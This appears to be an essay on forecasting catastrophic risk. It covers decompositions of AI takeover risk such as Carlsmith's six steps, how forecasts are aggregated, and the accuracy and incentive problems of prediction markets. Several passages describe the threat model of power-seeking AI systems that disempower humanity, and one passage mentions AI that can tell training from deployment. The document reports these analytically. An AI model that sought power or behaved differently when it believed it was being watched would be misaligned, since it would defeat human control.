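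Bayesians reply that a decision still needs a single weighting. Suppose a government can buy a safeguard that would certainly prevent a catastrophe, at 5% of what the catastrophe would cost. It should buy if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. With a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, an official who acts on Belief treats none of the ignorance as danger and will refuse, while one who acts on Plausibility treats all of it as danger and will buy. Both have chosen a weight, and a Bayesian would rather they state it. A reader of AI Snake Oil made the same point: governments must divide money between risks, and however they do it, their priorities will reflect a judgement about likelihood.

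Masrani argues in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* that choices don't have to work like this. In Masrani's alternative, people propose courses of action, criticise them as hard as they can until only one survives, and choose that one. This is a good way to discard bad plans. But a plan to track asteroids and a plan to stockpile vaccines may both survive every criticism, and an official with a fixed budget and a deadline must still decide how much to spend on each.

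Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Alexander has no reason to object, since he says that anyone curious about the evidence behind a number can ask. The answers can change what an official does even when the probability stays at 25%. If the experts know the risk well, more research will add little and the official may as well decide now. If they know almost nothing, it may be worth funding research first, unless the danger is so close that waiting would do more harm than the research could prevent.

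## Breaking a catastrophe into steps and combining the guesses

A forecaster who has little idea how likely a catastrophe is may know more about the events that would have to come first. She can list those events in order, estimate the chance of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of a war between two nuclear powers in the next fifty years, and a 10% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Her estimate of the chance of a nuclear war between them in that period is then 2%.

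Forecasters call this method decomposition. Rationalists value it partly because two people who disagree about the overall probability can find out which step causes the disagreement. Rationalists also hope that people judge small questions better than large ones, which is hard to confirm when the large question is whether humanity will go extinct.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known decomposition for AI. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote it before ChatGPT appeared. In his scenario, people build AI systems with faulty goals, the systems seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and people cannot take it back. He divided the scenario into six steps, all occurring by 2070, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

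1. Developers can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
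4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the first two steps gives 52%. The third step lowers the total to 21%, the fourth to 14%, and the last two to 5.1%. Carlsmith rounded this to 5% and thought another percentage point or two might be right to account for scenarios that don't quite fit the steps. He called the figure "highly-unstable". Adding ten points to every step (with the last capped at 100%) gives 13%, and subtracting ten points from every step gives 1.6%. These totals differ about eightfold, yet few people could say with confidence whether step 4 should be 55%, 65% or 75%.

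In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% in a brief note, without giving new figures for the steps. Raising the probability of each step by less than ten percentage points would have been enough to produce the new estimate.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky has used the forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple stage fallacy. Anyone can make an outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability, since even ten stages at 80% each multiply to about 11%.

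One surprise doesn't refute a method, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Multiplying the stages is valid, but each estimate has to assume that the earlier stages have already happened, and people forget this. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. Similarly, anyone who estimates Carlsmith's fifth step has to imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, although their developers had strong reasons to prevent it. People in that world have probably found AI harder to control than they hoped, so a forecaster who pictures today's world may put step 5 too low. The estimate could also be too high, because a disaster on that scale might frighten governments into acting in time.

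People also avoid extreme figures for single steps, which makes a large difference over a long chain. Six steps at 98% each give a combined probability of 89%, while six at 85% give 38%.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who reviewed the report, thinks the chain should instead list everything that has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival takes six steps and each has an 80% chance, the risk of catastrophe is 74%. If catastrophe takes six steps and each has an 80% chance, the risk is 26%. A forecaster who answers 80% to every question can therefore reach either total, depending on which list she is given. The fallacy is a good reason to write the list both ways and see whether the answers agree, but it gives no reason to think that the true risk is high.

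A chain also covers only one route to an outcome. If two other independent routes each had a 5% chance, the total would be 14%. Carlsmith was explicitly examining one specific worry, so this objection applies mainly to readers who take 5% for the whole risk from AI. Another reviewer, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gave probabilities for the six steps that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He evidently thought the steps left something out, or did not trust his own answers to them.

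The number of steps is also arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument with different claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Soares merged the six steps into three, gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, and reached about 77%. In principle, the division doesn't change the total, since a step with a 40% chance can become two steps with a 63% chance each. In practice, someone who estimates those two steps separately may give each 50%, which cuts the total by more than a third.

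People who agree on the conclusion can still disagree about what a vague step means. In a later argument on LessWrong, Yudkowsky ridiculed step 2 as giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI that pursues goals. A second user, who also thought the report seriously underestimated the risk, pointed out that the step concerns *strong incentives* to build systems with all the properties in step 1, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. A third user offered to bet that such incentives already existed and suggested a billion dollars of annual spending as the test. The second user had meant far more than that, so the two had to agree on what the step meant before they could bet.

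### How other forecasters filled in the steps

The philosopher David Thorstad, who also reviewed the report, put the total at 0.00002%. Kokotajlo's 65% is more than three million times higher. Most of the gap comes from step 3, to which Thorstad gave 0.1% and Kokotajlo 75%, and step 5, to which they gave 0.5% and 95%. Breaking the estimate into steps showed them where they disagree but did not bring them closer to agreement.

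Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's research, asked a group of superforecasters about the same steps. They first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and gave their final figures in May 2023. The table shows their medians.

| Step | Original report, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful planning systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
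| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought the first three steps were more likely than Carlsmith did, giving them a combined chance of 42% compared with his 21%. They gave the last three a combined chance of 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They thought it quite likely that people would build powerful AI that is hard to make safe, but expected them to prevent or contain the damage. Their answers changed his view only slightly, because he found little in their written arguments to persuade him and was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

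Some of this disagreement is over whether a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. That is largely an ethical question, and skill at forecasting gives nobody special authority on it. If the superforecasters had accepted 95% for step 6, the product of their estimates would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

Their overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their answers. Medians can create such a gap without anyone making a mistake, even though it looks like the multiple stage fallacy. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, warn that combining the medians for separate steps can give a substantially different result from the median for the whole. Suppose three people estimate two steps. The first says 20% and 90%, the second says 90% and 20%, and the third says 20% to both. The median for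 each step is 20%, and these multiply to 4%, but the three people's own totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%.

Wording also affected the estimates. The same group gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would exist by 2070, half the chance they gave for the systems in step 1. The definitions differ, but perhaps not by enough to justify so large a gap.

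### Which average?

Anyone who wants one number from several forecasters has to average their forecasts, and when the probabilities are small, the choice of formula greatly affects the result. Worried forecasters gave a 25% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and sceptics gave 0.1%. The arithmetic mean (half the sum) is 12.6%, while the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 1.6%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 3 and 1 to 999, and gives about 1 to 55, or 1.8%.

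The plain geometric mean can give chances of survival and catastrophe that don't add up to 100%. Survival estimates of 75% and 99.9% have a geometric mean of 86.6%, which together with the 1.6% for catastrophe makes only 88%. The geometric mean of odds avoids this problem, so the serious choice is between that and the arithmetic mean.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one group is right and you have no idea which. But it barely depends on how sceptical the sceptics are. If they had said one in a billion, the mean would still be 12.5%. The geometric mean of odds has done better in two large comparisons of forecasts with known outcomes. It also responds sensibly to evidence, since a discovery that doubles everyone's odds doubles the group's odds too. But one very confident sceptic can lower it a lot. Adding a third forecaster who says one in a million reduces it to 0.07%, while the arithmetic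 mean falls only to 8.4%.

A formula's success on ordinary questions is weak evidence that it works when forecasts differ by a factor of 250. Yet the choice of formula can change a decision. An official who should buy a safeguard if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 5% would buy it if they used the arithmetic mean, but not if they used the geometric mean of odds.

"Dissolving AI Risk", an essay by the health economist Bates, led to a long argument about this choice. Bates entered it in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. For the essay, 42 readers of LessWrong, Astral Codex Ten and the Effective Altruism Forum estimated probabilities for a version of the six steps. A computer then drew one answer at random for each step, usually from different people, and multiplied them. After 5,000 repetitions, the geometric mean of odds was 1.6%,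 and about half the results were below 3%. Bates and the essay's readers also calculated other totals from the same answers.

| How to combine the 42 people's answers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average each step by the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.6% |
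| Multiply each person's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Bates explains the low figure by pointing out that a chain's total can't exceed its lowest answer, because no step can exceed 100%. This is true, but mixing people's answers exaggerates the effect. One reader imagined a person who gives 10% to all six steps and another who gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Chains that mix their answers at random average only 2.6%, because nearly all include at least one 10%. Yet neither person thinks some steps are likely and others unlikely. Bates replied that answers to most steps were not strongly correlated in the survey, and the table partly supports this. Keeping each person's answers together raises the 1.6% only to 2.3%, although it nearly doubles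 the arithmetic mean.

The choice of average is the more serious problem. Bates's simulations gave a 7.6% chance of a world in which the risk is above 35%. That possibility alone contributes at least 2.7 percentage points (7.6% of 35%) to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%. If the simulations describe the worlds we might live in, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 9.6%.

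Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people see no sign of aliens. Averages are misleading on that question. If a coin toss decided whether the universe holds ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of finding none. With risks, the average is the right figure to use. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is the average of the two, 18%.

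Bates argues more convincingly that the spread of possible risks matters as well as the average. Suppose a bad electrician wired some of the houses in a neighbourhood. Those houses now have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. A buyer should find out who wired her house before she insures it as if it had the average risk. This is good advice when the spread reflects facts she can discover, but the spread in the survey reflects how 42 readers answered, and nobody knows how closely their disagreements match the real possibilities.

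### Steps with a record

Some catastrophes can be broken into steps that people have observed. Research that makes flu viruses more transmissible could start a pandemic if a laboratory worker caught the virus and the laboratory then failed to contain it. Beard and colleagues describe several studies that multiply the chances of these two events. If one such laboratory in 500 had an infection each year, and one infection in 20 caused an outbreak outside, each laboratory would cause an outbreak about once in 10,000 years.

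This chain rests on better evidence than the six steps for AI because there are past laboratory infections to count, but its results are no more stable. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who favoured a moratorium on the research, used the same simple model as Ron Fouchier, a virologist who carries it out, and their estimates differed from his by a factor of more than ten million. Researchers can use the record of infections to investigate why. Fouchier argues that anyone who uses past accidents must allow for rising safety standards, and inspectors could test how much that matters by counting infections in modern laboratories. There is no similar record of how often a trillion-dollar AI disaster goes on to disempower humanity. In the literature that Beard and colleagues reviewed, every source on the threat from AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

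Engineers have tools that address two of the objections to a simple chain. A fault tree shows several routes to a failure, with "and" where every event must happen and "or" where any one is enough. A Bayesian network also shows how each event changes the probability of the others. But the modeller has to supply a figure for each connection, and where evidence is sparse, the modeller's starting assumptions can largely determine the result. Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks among the best methods available, but in 2020 they found that nobody had used one to study existential risk directly.

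### Questions that settle sooner

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find steps whose outcomes people will learn long before any catastrophe. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each for the chance that AI causes human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They then asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot, and turned these into 75 questions with exact resolution rules.

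Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimate of extinction risk if it did or did not happen. Suppose one of them puts extinction at 1% and gives some event a 10% chance of happening by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 5.5% if it happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 10% of 5.5% plus 90% of 0.5% is 1%. The question is informative because either answer would change her estimate. A question about an event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening is much less informative to her.

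By this measure, nine of the 13 new questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The top question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.3% of the maximum. A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test scored 0.27%. Another strong question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country will do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

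Even 6.3% is low, because a superforecaster who learned the answer to the best question would, on average, still be nearly as unsure about extinction as before. The results come from eight people who made quick judgements about very small probabilities, and the study measured only how far they expected to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, when the first questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would.

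## What prediction markets have delivered

People lose nothing by guessing carelessly in a survey, however well its designers break the question into steps. Prediction markets are supposed to fix that by having people bet money on their answers. In 2007 the economist Kenneth Arrow, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued in a joint statement that these markets could substantially improve public and private decisions. The markets were tiny then, but by January 2026 people were trading more than $20 billion a month on them, up from $1.2 billion in early 2025, according to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*. There is now a lot of evidence about how well they predict the answers to ordinary questions, such as those about elections, inflation and the weather.

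### What a market needs

The accuracy of a prediction market's price depends on how much reason people have to correct it. Suppose a careful researcher discovers that an event has a 20% chance, and can buy 10,000 contracts, each paying $1 if it happens, at an average of 16 cents. She expects to make $400, which won't pay for a week's work. She needs a much bigger market, with many people willing to sell to her at too low a price.

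Informed traders can profit only if other participants lose money on average. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks only three groups will keep doing so, in a post that Scott Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. They are naive traders who bet on bad opinions, organisations that subsidise a market to get information, and hedgers who accept a small expected loss as the price of insurance. Hanson always hoped for subsidies, but few organisations pay for a forecast that everyone else can then use for free. That leaves mostly naive traders, and Buterin worries that platforms which depend on them will try to attract more. The top 1% of Polymarket users take 76.5% of the gains, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars*.

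There would be little trading in a prediction market without people who are poorly informed or bet for reasons other than profit. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that rational traders who share the same prior beliefs will not trade. If everyone is well informed and wants only to profit, each trader has reason to suspect that anyone offering a bet knows something they don't.

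Traders also need questions that settle soon and are worded to leave little room for dispute. Quick settlement lets traders collect their winnings and lets everyone learn whose judgement to trust. In early 2026 a Manifold market with 25 forecasters put the chance that the American midterm elections would not count as free and fair at 41%, while Metaculus put it at 8%. Much of that gap may come from differences in the rules, because the Metaculus question allowed election observers to report isolated problems and still call the vote fair.

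### Elections

The 2024 presidential election was the biggest test so far. Through that autumn, markets gave Donald Trump a chance 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based models did. Critics blamed the traders, who they said were mostly young men betting on their own politics. Crane and Strumpf checked this in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), using trading records that Kalshi supplied. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. But most of the money came from Democratic areas, and 60% of it still went on Republican positions. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their positions did not correlate with the politics of their home areas. This is good evidence that active traders bet to make money,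 and that a market can work with a very unrepresentative crowd.

The evidence that markets beat the polls is less impressive. In the national race, Kalshi and the other markets without a cap on stakes had Brier scores (lower is better) between 0.166 and 0.185, while the three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. A constant forecast of 59% for Trump would have scored 0.168, and a constant 50% would have scored 0.25. So the whole difference comes from leaning towards Trump in a race he won. If Harris had won, the 59% forecast would have scored 0.348 and the models would have looked better. The seven battleground states add little evidence, because Trump won them all.

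Kalshi also beat two of the models across nineteen Senate races. In 24 House districts, though, FiveThirtyEight's model did better, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241 (lower is better). Kalshi had opened those contracts six days before the vote and they attracted less than $250,000 in total, so traders had little to gain from research. Crane and Strumpf also point to the betting markets that operated in New York from 1884 to 1940, which picked the winner of nearly every presidential election. That record is stronger evidence than a single win in 2024, although picking winners is easier than getting probabilities right.

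*Prediction Markets?*, a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign, is much less favourable. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt was the smallest of the three and limited each trader to $850 per contract. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) suggests that such caps may stop a few rich traders from dominating the price, but the platforms differ in too many other ways for it to be sure. The platforms also listed different questions, and well-calibrated markets at 60% will point to the wrong outcome 40% of the time. Crane and Strumpf found PredictIt less accurate than the uncapped markets on the presidential race itself.

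Clinton and Huang found that identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges, and that opportunities to profit from these gaps peaked in the final two weeks. These findings are harder to explain away, because traders in an efficient market would have closed the gaps.

### The price of unlikely outcomes

A contract on a catastrophe would usually be a longshot, and economists have long found that racetrack bettors overpay for longshots. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, looked for the same bias in 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. In general, events with higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate as the closing date approached. But people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. For a 5-cent contract, a loss of that size means the event happens only about 2% of the time.

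Traders gain little by correcting such a price. If the true chance is 3%, someone who bets against a 5-cent contract stakes 95 cents to make 2 cents on average, before fees. Bürgi and colleagues found the bias at every level of trading volume, though it appeared to weaken in 2025.

On Polymarket, the measured size of the bias depends on how researchers weight the contracts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Buyers of contracts below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar spent, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true loss could be zero. Giving every contract equal weight reduces the loss to 6 cents. Grouping related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election, and giving each group equal weight turns it into a gain of 4 cents. Longshots lost money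 in politics and cryptocurrency under both contract and dollar weighting, but made money in sports, so no single discount will turn every low price into a good probability.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to study how the errors vary with subject and time to settlement. Le estimates the power, b, that converts the market's odds into the true odds, leaving aside any general tilt towards yes or no. Prices are calibrated if b is 1 and too close to 50% if it is higher. For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before they settle, b is 1.83, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 83%, and a price of 10 cents implies about 2%. Across all subjects, b rises from an average of 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Weather prices, however, are too extreme in the last two days.

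Bürgi and colleagues found a smaller bias in politics than in most other subjects. Le's finding differs, which may be because Le counts individual trades, giving a few heavily traded elections much more influence.

None of these studies tests the very low probabilities that matter most for existential risk. Le leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95. Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent, so risks of one in a thousand and one in a million would look the same. Still, an error of a factor of two or three would be small compared with the 250-fold gap between worried and sceptical forecasters of AI extinction. A market on extinction that worked as well as Kalshi does on ordinary questions would be a great improvement.

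It is still unclear whether betting real money makes forecasts more accurate. Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, examined the question in the magazine Asterisk (2026). He says Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years without any betting. But too few questions appeared on both kinds of site for him to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Metaculus or with Manifold's play-money markets. Within Kalshi and Polymarket, he found that higher trading volume was associated with greater accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, which made up about a quarter of his sample. He found no significant relationship in shorter markets. Nobody has shown that Polymarket is "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now", as its founder, Shayne Coplan, claims.

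### What traders bet on

Sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume by Schwarz's count. On Polymarket, sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for over 80%. Schwarz then removed categories he considered useless and sorted the rest by the kind of benefit they might provide.

| Possible benefit | Markets | Volume | Schwarz's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks, such as a military strike or bank failure | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Useful for following known risks, but not for detecting new ones |
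| Interpreting news, such as its effect on the chance of recession | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | Mostly repeats what other forecasters say, only faster |
| Planning for policy, such as tariffs | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | Tariff markets are valuable, but few people use the rest |
| Checking the claims of leaders | 184 | $173 million | Unlikely to change any decision |
| Producing new information, such as AI milestones | Dozens on AI | $25 million | Promising, but the present questions are too poor |

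The success of prediction markets has been in monitoring events as they unfold. During the 2026 war with Iran, energy traders and shipping companies could follow the odds of escalation almost in real time, and newspapers quoted them. In June 2025, the markets gave a 58% chance of American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme that week, while many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. Bombers set out soon afterwards.

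In 1990, Hanson hoped that officials would learn from a market about a danger they were about to ignore. Schwarz thinks public markets can't do this, because a story must already be big before enough people will bet on it. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, as experts had recommended. They attracted an average of $8,000 each, and several of their forecasts were badly wrong. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, and cases then passed it. Schwarz did get a useful early warning from Metaculus, a forecasting site where no money is bet. He learned about COVID-19 there in February 2020, early enough to cancel a trip, though one person's experience is not much evidence.

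The AI markets also disappoint Schwarz. Kalshi has a market on which AI model will be best this week, settled by the ranking on Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. Schwarz can't imagine a regulator learning much from that. He ends by predicting that people will ask a chatbot instead, a conclusion in which he has a commercial interest because he now runs a company that provides AI forecasters. His trading figures, though, broadly match other people's.

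Alexander had predicted in his column that large, lightly regulated markets on world events would revolutionise society. In January 2026 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, "I don't feel revolutionized." He doesn't blame the prices. One market put the chance that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power within weeks at 20%, and Alexander thought this was probably the best estimate anyone could make. It helped him judge how much the protests in Iran mattered. He suggests other possible reasons he doesn't feel revolutionized. The news media may be slow to recognise the markets' value, few decisions may depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%, or the benefits may be real but hard to notice.

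His other suggestion, that the markets cover the wrong questions, is the most serious for existential risk. Alexander wants to know whether AI will be misaligned and whether selling American chips to China will help China win the AI race. Such questions are far off, conditional or hard to settle, and traders can make money more easily on sports. He also regrets any part his advocacy played in the spread of gambling, and says that in 2021 he could not have foreseen a government that restricted sports betting everywhere except on prediction markets.

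Many of his fellow enthusiasts at Manifest, a forecasting festival held in Berkeley, California, in June 2026, felt the same. WIRED's report, *Prediction Market Philosophers Got What They Wanted. They’re Not Happy About It*, describes people who feared that sports betting would turn the public and politicians against all prediction markets. Kalshi and Polymarket, which had sponsored earlier festivals, stayed away. David Bensoussan, who has made $1.6 million as a trader, asked what sports had to do with seeking the truth. Schwarz called the apps "straight-up predatory" and suggested that the government might ban sports gambling but leave other markets alone.

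Such a ban would remove most of Kalshi's business. Sports betting has not yet brought more money to serious questions. Its defenders usually argue that it should eventually do so, because it attracts the naive money that rewards research. Schwarz found that trading in his useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and has since fallen to about $466 million, while the platforms as a whole grew enormously. Their accuracy has not improved since early 2025.

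### Traders who can affect the outcome

Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, once ended an investor call by reading out a list of words because people had bet on whether he would say them. He did it as a joke, since he is a billionaire and the market was worth about $50,000. But a trader might be able to profit from a contract on an attack or an epidemic by causing the event.

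That fear helped to end an early government prediction market, the Policy Analysis Market. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it to forecast political and military events in the Middle East, including terrorism, and Hanson helped to design it. Its website gave the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as a possible contract. In July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project as a betting parlour for terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had traded, so it provided no evidence about whether such a market would be accurate or whether terrorists would use it.

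American law still reflects that reaction. In 2010 Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, the power to prohibit contracts on terrorism, assassination or war if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A 2011 CFTC regulation banned exchanges from listing them. As worded, it would bar a regulated exchange from offering a contract on a nuclear attack. Kalshi won the right to offer election contracts in court in 2024, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, as Defector's *Prediction Markets Are Betting On A Grim Future* recounts, but that case did not concern contracts on war or terrorism. Polymarket offered its war contracts from offshore.

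It is hard to separate bets on politics from bets on death. Kalshi took $54 million in bets on when Khamenei would leave power. After American and Israeli air strikes killed him on 28 February 2026, Kalshi cancelled the bets and refunded the money, saying it did not allow betting on death. Traders who had correctly predicted his fall were furious. People who expect a similar cancellation after a disaster have less reason to bet on one.

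Other traders may have known about military operations in advance. According to The Nation, one trader turned about $33,000 into $400,000 using an account probably opened a week before American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In the day before the strikes on Iran, traders placed more than 300 bets of at least $1,000, and at least 16 accounts each made over $100,000. Senator Chris Murphy thinks some of the people deciding on the war had probably bet on it. That would be worse than trading on secret information, because they could have made the decisions that won their bets. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that this happened.

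Alexander replies that insider trading harms other traders but makes the price more accurate, which helps everyone who reads it. Hanson's original scheme relied on insider trading, since he wanted employees to bet against companies that hid a danger. In 2024 many people suspected a trader who bet heavily on Trump of manipulating the market, but Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) points out that he moved the price towards the truth and stood to make almost $50 million. The argument for insider trading is attractive for catastrophes, because an engineer who knew that an AI company was concealing a serious accident could warn the world by betting on it, without having to persuade a journalist.

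The economist Justin Wolfers, who helped make the academic case for prediction markets, argues that this reply overlooks how insiders affect other traders. In Platypus Economics's *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They’ve Become* (2026), he discusses a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 betting on which words the president would say. Ordinary traders will stop trading if anyone on the other side might be such a person. Insiders can therefore make the current price more accurate while shrinking the market that later prices depend on. The warning may also come very late, as it did with the bets on the day before the strikes. An engineer who has bet on a disaster will also lose money if someone prevents it.

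Traders who can't affect the event may still try to change the report that settles the bet. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for The Times of Israel, wrote that an Iranian missile had struck Israel. Many Polymarket users had bet that no missile would get through that day. Intercepted missiles did not count under the rules, so they demanded that he describe the wreckage as fragments of an intercepted missile. One, who had staked $900,000, threatened his life and claimed to know where his family was. In another case, someone altered a respected institute's map of the war in Ukraine shortly before a market settled, so that it wrongly showed Russia in control of the town of Myrnohrad. Polymarket paid out based on the false map, and the institute dismissed an employee.

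Polymarket defends its war markets as an "invaluable" source of information. The New Republic's *Prediction Markets Are Eroding Our Civic Soul* compares their early movements to a horoscope, which is hard to reconcile with the studies of accuracy. Alexander adds that a few scandals are unsurprising when Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand. That is a fair defence of the average price, but a contract on a laboratory leak or an AI accident could depend on one inspector's report. With a great deal of money at stake, the inspector would face the same pressure as Fabian.

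## Why a bet on human extinction gives the wrong price

Someone who correctly bets that humanity will die out collects nothing, because she is dead and so is everyone who owed her money. Hanson pointed this out in 1990. Lesser disasters also distort prices if they change what money is worth, and the error spreads to contracts on other events.

### What the winnings are worth

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a disaster happens. Let p be the chance of the disaster, q the price of the contract, and c the value of a dollar after the disaster compared with its value now. If c is 0.1, because banks have closed and shops are nearly empty, a dollar will do a trader only as much good as ten cents does today. If the disaster happens, she gains 1 − q dollars, worth c each. If it doesn't, she loses q dollars at full value. A trader who doesn't mind risk breaks even when

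pc(1 − q) = (1 − p)q,

so the most she will pay is

q = pc / (pc + 1 − p).

For a disaster with a 10% chance, the formula gives these prices:

| Value of a dollar after the disaster (c) | Price of the contract |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25 cents |
| 1 | 10 cents |
| 0.5 | 5 cents |
| 0.1 | 1 cent |
| 0 (extinction) | nothing |

The first row applies to a flood that destroys the trader's house but leaves the economy intact. She will need money badly, so she pays more for the bet than the odds justify, as people do for insurance. In worse disasters, money loses its use and the price falls below the true probability. For extinction, the price is zero whether the risk is one in a million or nine in ten.

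Nobody can correct the price without knowing c. A price of 1 cent implies a 1% chance of disaster if c is 1, a 9% chance if c is 0.1, and a 50% chance if c is 0.01. The value of c also depends on the trader and the currency. An Australian who expects her government to survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could still use winnings in Australian dollars, but winnings in American dollars may be worth little to her.

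Some people might buy extinction contracts anyway, as a public warning. But anyone who sells to them cannot lose, because the seller keeps the money if humanity survives, and no buyer is left to collect if it doesn't. Sellers therefore have a reason to push the price back down even if the warning is well founded.

### Contracts on other events

A contract that pays $1 if a die shows 4, 5 or 6 has a 50% chance of paying out. If a 1 would end the world and cancel every bet, traders would care only about the other five rolls. The contract wins on three of those five, so they would pay 60 cents for it.

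In general, traders price an event at its probability given that humanity survives until the contract settles. That price equals the event's true probability multiplied by

(1 − chance of extinction if the event happens) / (1 − overall chance of extinction).

Suppose traders give a 40% chance that governments sign a treaty on AI by some date. They put the chance of extinction before that date at 10% overall, but at only 5% if governments sign. They will pay about 42 cents for a contract on the treaty.

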